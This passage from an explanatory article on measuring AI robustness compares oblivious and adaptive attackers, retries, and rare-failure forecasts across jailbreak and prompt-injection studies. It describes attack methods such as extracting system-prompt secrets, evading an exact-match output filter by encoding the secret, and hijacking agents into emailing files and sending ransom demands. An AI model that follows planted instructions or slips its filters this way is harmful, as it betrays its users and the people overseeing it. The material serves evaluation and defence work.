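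Reš and colleagues test only the defence-unaware attacker, using fixed prompts from 22 kinds of jailbreak on 33 models. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 10 for how fully it complied with the harmful request. The share of responses scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. They state that they do not claim robustness against adaptive attackers, and cite adaptive attacks that mostly succeeded more than 95% of the time against a similar defence.

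The result shows that the defence helps against old attacks, but that more than a quarter of responses remain harmful even when the attacker knows nothing about it. It doesn't show how much protection would remain against someone who knew the rule. The paper illustrates the learned rule, so anyone who deployed it unchanged would be using a publicly known defence. Replacing it with a new rule learned the same way would take about 1.2 million model responses (50 candidate rules × 105 rounds × 230 prompts), and the judge would have to score each one.

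Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used an adaptive attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, such as an access token, into a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. Another language model wrote ten attacks per round and improved them using the chatbot's responses. Adding security rules to the prompt failed after 49 rounds, and the strongest of the other single defences failed after 277. Only the configurations with an output filter, a program that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt, had no leaks. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks against these configurations, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

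How the study counted leaks matters more than the number of attacks. The filter and the scoring program both search for exact pieces of text. The filter blocked any response that quoted a secret exactly, so that response never counted as a leak. If the chatbot encoded the secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter could let it through and the scoring program would miss it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The attacker used the same scores to decide which attacks to improve, and an attack that produced an encoded secret would have scored zero, so the attacker would not have developed it further. An attacker who knew how the filter worked would probably have tried encoding first.

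The study also doesn't show that the filter was necessary to protect the three secrets. When Deep and colleagues combined all the other defences without it, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but the worst leak scored only 0.10. Each secret was worth 0.30, so these leaks exposed the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions, but none of the secrets word for word.

An output filter of this kind suits a short list of exact strings that should never appear in a response. It can't detect harmful advice, because a chatbot can phrase it in too many ways to list. For agents, a program can check some actions exactly, as RATION does, but it can't always determine whether a permitted action serves the user or the attacker.

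Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, also recommend keeping credentials out of prompts. A separate program can hold the access token and carry out the operations that need it. The chatbot then can't reveal the token in any wording or encoding, even to an attacker who knows the whole design. The attacker might still trick the chatbot into requesting an operation, though.

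## How does each threat model change a defender's estimate of risk?

An attack success rate describes one kind of attacker, but a defender usually faces several. Expected harm adds up what each kind does:

$$H = \sum_i n_i\, s_i\, h_i.$$

Attackers of type $i$ make $n_i$ attempts in some period, a share $s_i$ of those attempts succeeds, and each success causes harm $h_i$ on average. A robustness evaluation measures only $s_i$, and only for the attacker in its threat model.

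Suppose a bank's fraud detector faces 10,000 attempts a year. Oblivious attackers make 9,900 of them and succeed 1% of the time. Knowledgeable attackers make the other 100 and succeed 95% of the time.

| Attacker | Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 9,900 | 1% | 99 |
| Knowledgeable | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.94% | 194 |

The knowledgeable attackers make 1% of the attempts but cause about half of the successful frauds. A bank that tested its detector only with old attacks would expect 100 successful frauds a year and get 194. If it tested only with adaptive attacks and assumed that every fraudster would use them, it would expect 9,500.

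If knowledgeable attackers make a share $q$ of the attempts, the overall success rate is $0.01 + 0.94q$. It is 1.1% when $q$ is 0.1% and 5.7% when $q$ is 5%. If $q$ is 1% and the adaptive test had measured 80% instead of 95%, the overall rate would fall only from 1.94% to 1.79%. Once an adaptive attack succeeds most of the time, the bank would learn more from finding out how common knowledgeable attackers are than from measuring the attack's success rate more exactly. However, it is much harder to measure how common they are.

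The harm a successful attack does can matter more than how often attacks succeed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how often planted instructions could make an agent carry out five tasks for an attacker. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The worst was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely, and CAISI warns that a low success rate for data theft is not a reason to ignore it.

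Suppose the harmless email succeeds 90% of the time and does 1 unit of harm, while the ransom attack succeeds 10% of the time and does 1,000 units. A defence that stopped every harmless email and no ransom attacks would cut the average success rate from 50% to 5% but would cut expected harm by less than 1%.

The harm from a successful attack may also depend on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has studied the bank's detector will probably try larger payments. If knowledgeable and oblivious attackers succeed the same number of times, but each knowledgeable attacker's success costs the bank ten times as much, knowledgeable attackers cause 91% of the bank's losses.

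### When a working attack spreads

The sum treats the two groups as separate, but oblivious attackers can copy a knowledgeable attacker's method. If 2% of the oblivious attempts used a copied method that worked 95% of the time, the bank's yearly total would nearly double, from 194 successes to 380. If 10% did, the total would be about 1,125, or 11.2% of all attempts.

This affects which defence the bank should buy. Suppose one product halves the success rate of oblivious attacks and another halves that of knowledgeable attacks, including copies of them. Before the attack spreads, the products are almost equally good. The first leaves 145 successful attacks a year and the second leaves 147. Once a tenth of the oblivious attempts use the attack, the first leaves about 1,080 and the second about 607.

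Risk also depends on when a leak happens. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates how an AI developer's risk changes when someone releases a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any harmful request. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) The simulation gives each misuse attempt a random start date. An attempt's chance of success grows with the time the attacker has spent on it, slowly while the safeguards work and faster once the jailbreak is out.

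In the simulation, attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress. If an attacker has taken 30 days to reach a 2% chance of success that would have taken three days without safeguards, the simulation continues as though this were day three of an unprotected attempt. It then multiplies successes by the expected damage from each, which gives a level of risk that changes from day to day.

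A short leak can account for most of a year's successful attacks. If every fraudster had the working attack for ten days before the bank fixed the detector, and attempts continued at the usual pace, the year's successes would rise from 194 to about 449. The true number would probably be higher, since news of a working attack attracts more attempts.

One attack can also reach many victims at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1, the safety-test report published with the model, gives the example of an attacker who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If the email works, it compromises every agent that summarises one of those inboxes. Suppose the email has a 1% chance of compromising any given agent. If the agents responded independently, about ten of the thousand would fail. If they all responded alike, there would be a 99% chance that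 none failed and a 1% chance that all did. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but a company that could survive ten compromised accounts might not survive a thousand.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can often try more than once. If each try at a particular input succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. Inputs differ, so the success rate for a whole system is the average of this over the inputs:

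$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_j)^k\right].$$

Averaging the $p_j$ first and putting the mean into the formula overstates the attacker's success whenever the $p_j$ differ and $k$ is more than 1, because extra tries add nothing on inputs that have already failed and little on those that almost never fail.

The detector with six removable features shows the difference. Removing one feature at random works one time in six on half of the items and never on the rest, so the mean is 1/12. After five tries:

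$$\text{correct: } \tfrac12\left[1-\left(\tfrac56\right)^5\right] + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = 29.9\%, \qquad \text{using the mean: } 1-\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^5 = 35.3\%.$$

The gap grows with more tries. After 50 tries, the formula with the mean gives 98.7%, but the true rate cannot exceed 50% because half of the items withstand every single-feature attack. Pairs have no such limit, since a random pair works on 60% of tries for half of the items and 40% for the other half. Five tries therefore succeed on 95.6% of items, while a defender who tested one random pair per item would have measured 50%.

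If a spammer sends five different items, chosen at random, and makes one random removal from each, the chance that at least one gets through is 35.3%. This figure does not apply to an attacker limited to one item, so a defender needs to know whether the attacker can switch to another.

The formula also assumes that attackers don't learn from failure. An attacker who remembers past attempts and never removes the same feature twice succeeds on 41.7% of items in five tries. This rate is higher than either figure above, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector to achieve it.

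#### Extrapolating to more tries

An evaluator who can run only 100 tries per input may want to predict the result of 10,000. The prediction depends on how many inputs have an attack success rate close to zero. Suppose the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After $k$ tries, the attack will still have failed on $1/(k+1)$ of the inputs, which is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. Using the mean rate of 50% for every input would give only 0.2% after nine tries.

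This is a power law, in which multiplying the number of tries by ten divides the remaining failures by a roughly constant factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why language models often show this pattern. On any single problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. But when many problems have very low success rates, the average failure rate across all problems falls much more slowly. Jailbreaks against Llama 3 8B didn't have this concentration of very low success rates, and their success didn't follow a power law.

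*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that jailbreak success follows a clean power law. It studies best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends many random variations of a request until one works. Earlier work had found that a power law gave way to faster, exponential improvement after enough tries. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this shift to the limited size of the test sets. Once the attacker has succeeded on every other request in a small set, only the hardest one remains to determine the curve.

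These disputes matter to a defender because the early part of a curve can reveal little about where it ends. On the six-feature detector, the success rates after one to five random removals are 8.3%, 15.3%, 21.1%, 25.9% and 29.9%. The curve stops at 50%, which a defender could not tell from these rates.

#### False successes

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 100 harmless answers will contain at least one false success 63% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in tests that sent models the same harmful requests repeatedly without any jailbreak. The apparent success rate was 100% when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model assessed the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

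Even at the lowest of these figures, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. But the study does not establish how many of the extra successes were incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes. Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

#### When failure has a price

Fraudsters can't try forever, because the bank may block them. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance $b$ of getting the attacker blocked for good. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or get blocked will succeed with probability

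$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}.$$

If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker blocked ($b = 10\%$), an oblivious attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts eventually succeeds 9.2% of the time. Without blocking, and with unlimited attempts, they would always succeed eventually. A knowledgeable attacker who succeeds on 95% of attempts still eventually succeeds 99.5% of the time, so blocking hardly affects them. Detecting failed attempts therefore mostly protects against attackers who need many attempts.

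### What developers report

CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks on AgentDojo unusually well. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on other tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A defender who relied on the old attacks would have underestimated the rate of successful hijacking by a factor of about seven.

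The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat environments that they weren't designed for. CAISI takes this as a sign that attackers may not need detailed information about the target system. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times on the five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 reports results for several attackers. One test uses 1,804 fixed attacks from public contests run by the security company Gray Swan. In one of these contests, according to CAISI, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, or roughly 600 attempts per person.

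Fixed attacks from the contests succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases on the first try, 0.7% within ten tries and 1.0% within 15. Anthropic leaves models that contestants had attacked directly out of the comparison, because contestants tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the 1.0% applies to attackers who have never seen Fable 5.1.

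The card's coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trains Shade on these same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new one. It therefore knows the scenarios very well but has not trained against the model under test. The card reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success, which makes it possible to check the formula that uses the mean. The table below does this for several of Anthropic's tests, CAISI's five tasks, and an earlier result for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported in February 2026:

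| Model and test | Success per try | Success within k tries | Formula using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks | 57% | 80% (k = 25) | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% (k = 200) | over 99.9% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 77.5% (k = 200) | over 99.9% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with extra filters | 2.05% | 45% (k = 200) | 98% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 17.5% (k = 200) | 45% |
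| Fable 5.1, web browsing | 2.64% | 9.1% (k = 10) | 23% |

The formula gives too high an estimate every time, which is expected when some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts at the same scenario may also be similar to one another, which would make the overestimate larger.

A stronger version of Shade, with longer training and more varied attacks, succeeded on 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without the extra filters, and in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Against an older model, Opus 5, the success rate per attempt rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker, so the stronger one reversed their ranking.

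The filters, which check the agent's tool results for injected instructions, cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filters. The filters therefore prevent most of the harm from an attacker who sends one email to each of many users, but almost none from an attacker who can make 200 attempts on a single company, unless the company notices the failed attempts.

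These figures cover both Fable 5.1 and an older model, Opus 4.8, because a separate safeguard against hacking sends many coding requests to the older model. Every successful attack in the stronger test came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Those requests may have been easier to handle, so this doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the ones sent to Opus 4.8. A customer's risk depends on the whole system, including the older model.

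Anthropic calls Shade's threat model deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting and risk being detected if they keep trying. Both points are reasonable for a typical attacker, but attackers can buy access to the same model and practise on it, and CAISI's attacks worked in environments they weren't designed for.

None of the attacks in the 110 web-browsing scenarios succeeded against Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. If these scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet, the defender could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.7% of scenarios were vulnerable to these attacks within ten tries. The attacks came from tests on an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result is little evidence of the risk from an attacker who practises against the new model and its safeguards.

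The agent had two kinds of safeguard, one checking what it reads and the other checking what it does. If each missed 10% of attacks and the misses were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. A knowledgeable attacker looks for attacks that both safeguards miss, so multiplying the two miss rates gives a fair estimate only for attackers who don't search for such attacks.

The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card.

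OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August 2026 update. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and 3.77% of indirect attacks, which use planted instructions. TechRepublic notes that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a real breach.

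The success rate per attempt is compatible with a wide range of risks when an attacker can retry. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the tries were independent, an attacker with 25 tries would succeed 62% of the time against a model that fails on 3.77% of attempts. If 3.77% of scenarios always failed and the others never did, the same attacker would succeed only 3.77% of the time. Anthropic reports the number of scenarios with at least one success, which narrows the range.

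### Forecasting failures that tests don't find

A test with 1,000 prompts can miss a failure that is almost certain to happen once millions of people use a model. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets a harmful answer half the time, and the rest never do. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. But 100,000 prompts from real users would contain about ten of them, and the chance of at least one harmful answer would be over 99%.

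Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. Instead of recording only whether a prompt produced a harmful answer, they measure the probability that it would, even if this is one in a million. If $p_i$ is the probability for prompt $i$, the chance of at least one harmful answer from $n$ prompts is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

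Most of this risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues base their forecast on the top end of the distribution. They give each prompt a score, $-\ln(-\ln p_i)$. Extreme-value theory suggests that, near the top, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall linearly as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

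For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts have a probability of at least $10^{-8}$ and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, and if the scores follow a straight line, it halves again each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The forecast is therefore $10^{-2}$ for the top 1 in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the top 1 in 100,000. A developer who had seen no harmful answers in 1,000 prompts could expect a deployment with 100,000 prompts to include one that produces a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

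Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. In most tests, they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. Their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000.

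The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When based on 1,000 prompts, forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. A forecast with that much error can still be useful if the alternative is to assume that a failure nobody has seen is impossible.

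These forecasts help to estimate $s_i$ for oblivious attackers who make very many attempts. They don't apply to knowledgeable attackers, because Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers may adapt, and point out that searching for failures can turn up ones too rare to occur in practice. That objection is fair when nobody is searching, but an attacker who finds a one-in-a-billion prompt by searching can use it every day.

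### What a good result supports

A low attack success rate supports different conclusions depending on what the test attacker knew and could change. Suppose oblivious attackers facing the six-feature detector remove features at random, while knowledgeable ones remove the features whose removal is most likely to evade detection. With the bank's mixture of 99% oblivious and 1% knowledgeable attempts, 8.75% would succeed if attackers could remove one feature, and 50.5% if they could remove two. In this example, a defender who was wrong about how many features attackers could remove would misjudge the risk far more than one who overlooked the knowledgeable attackers.

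A high success rate is easier to interpret than a low one. If an oblivious attacker succeeds by changing one feature, an attacker who knows more or can change more features can succeed too. A high rate for a knowledgeable attacker who combines changes shows that the system can fail, but not that it will fail often.

| Attacker in the test | Changes allowed | What a low success rate supports | What it doesn't support | Direction of the error |
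|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Single | Old or random attacks that change one feature rarely work | Safety against attackers who know the defence or change several features | Too low for both of those attackers |
| Oblivious | Combined | Old or random attacks rarely work, even with several changes | Safety against attackers who can choose the right combination | Too low once someone studies the defence or shares a working attack |
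| Knowledgeable | Single | No single change works, if the test tried them all | Safety against pairs that work only together | Too low for attackers who can combine changes; too high for oblivious ones limited to one |
| Knowledgeable | Combined | Low risk from anyone limited to the same changes and number of tries, if the attack was strong | Safety against other kinds of change, more tries or attacks that nobody has found | Possibly too low for the worst case, since attacks give only a lower bound; probably too high for a mostly oblivious population |
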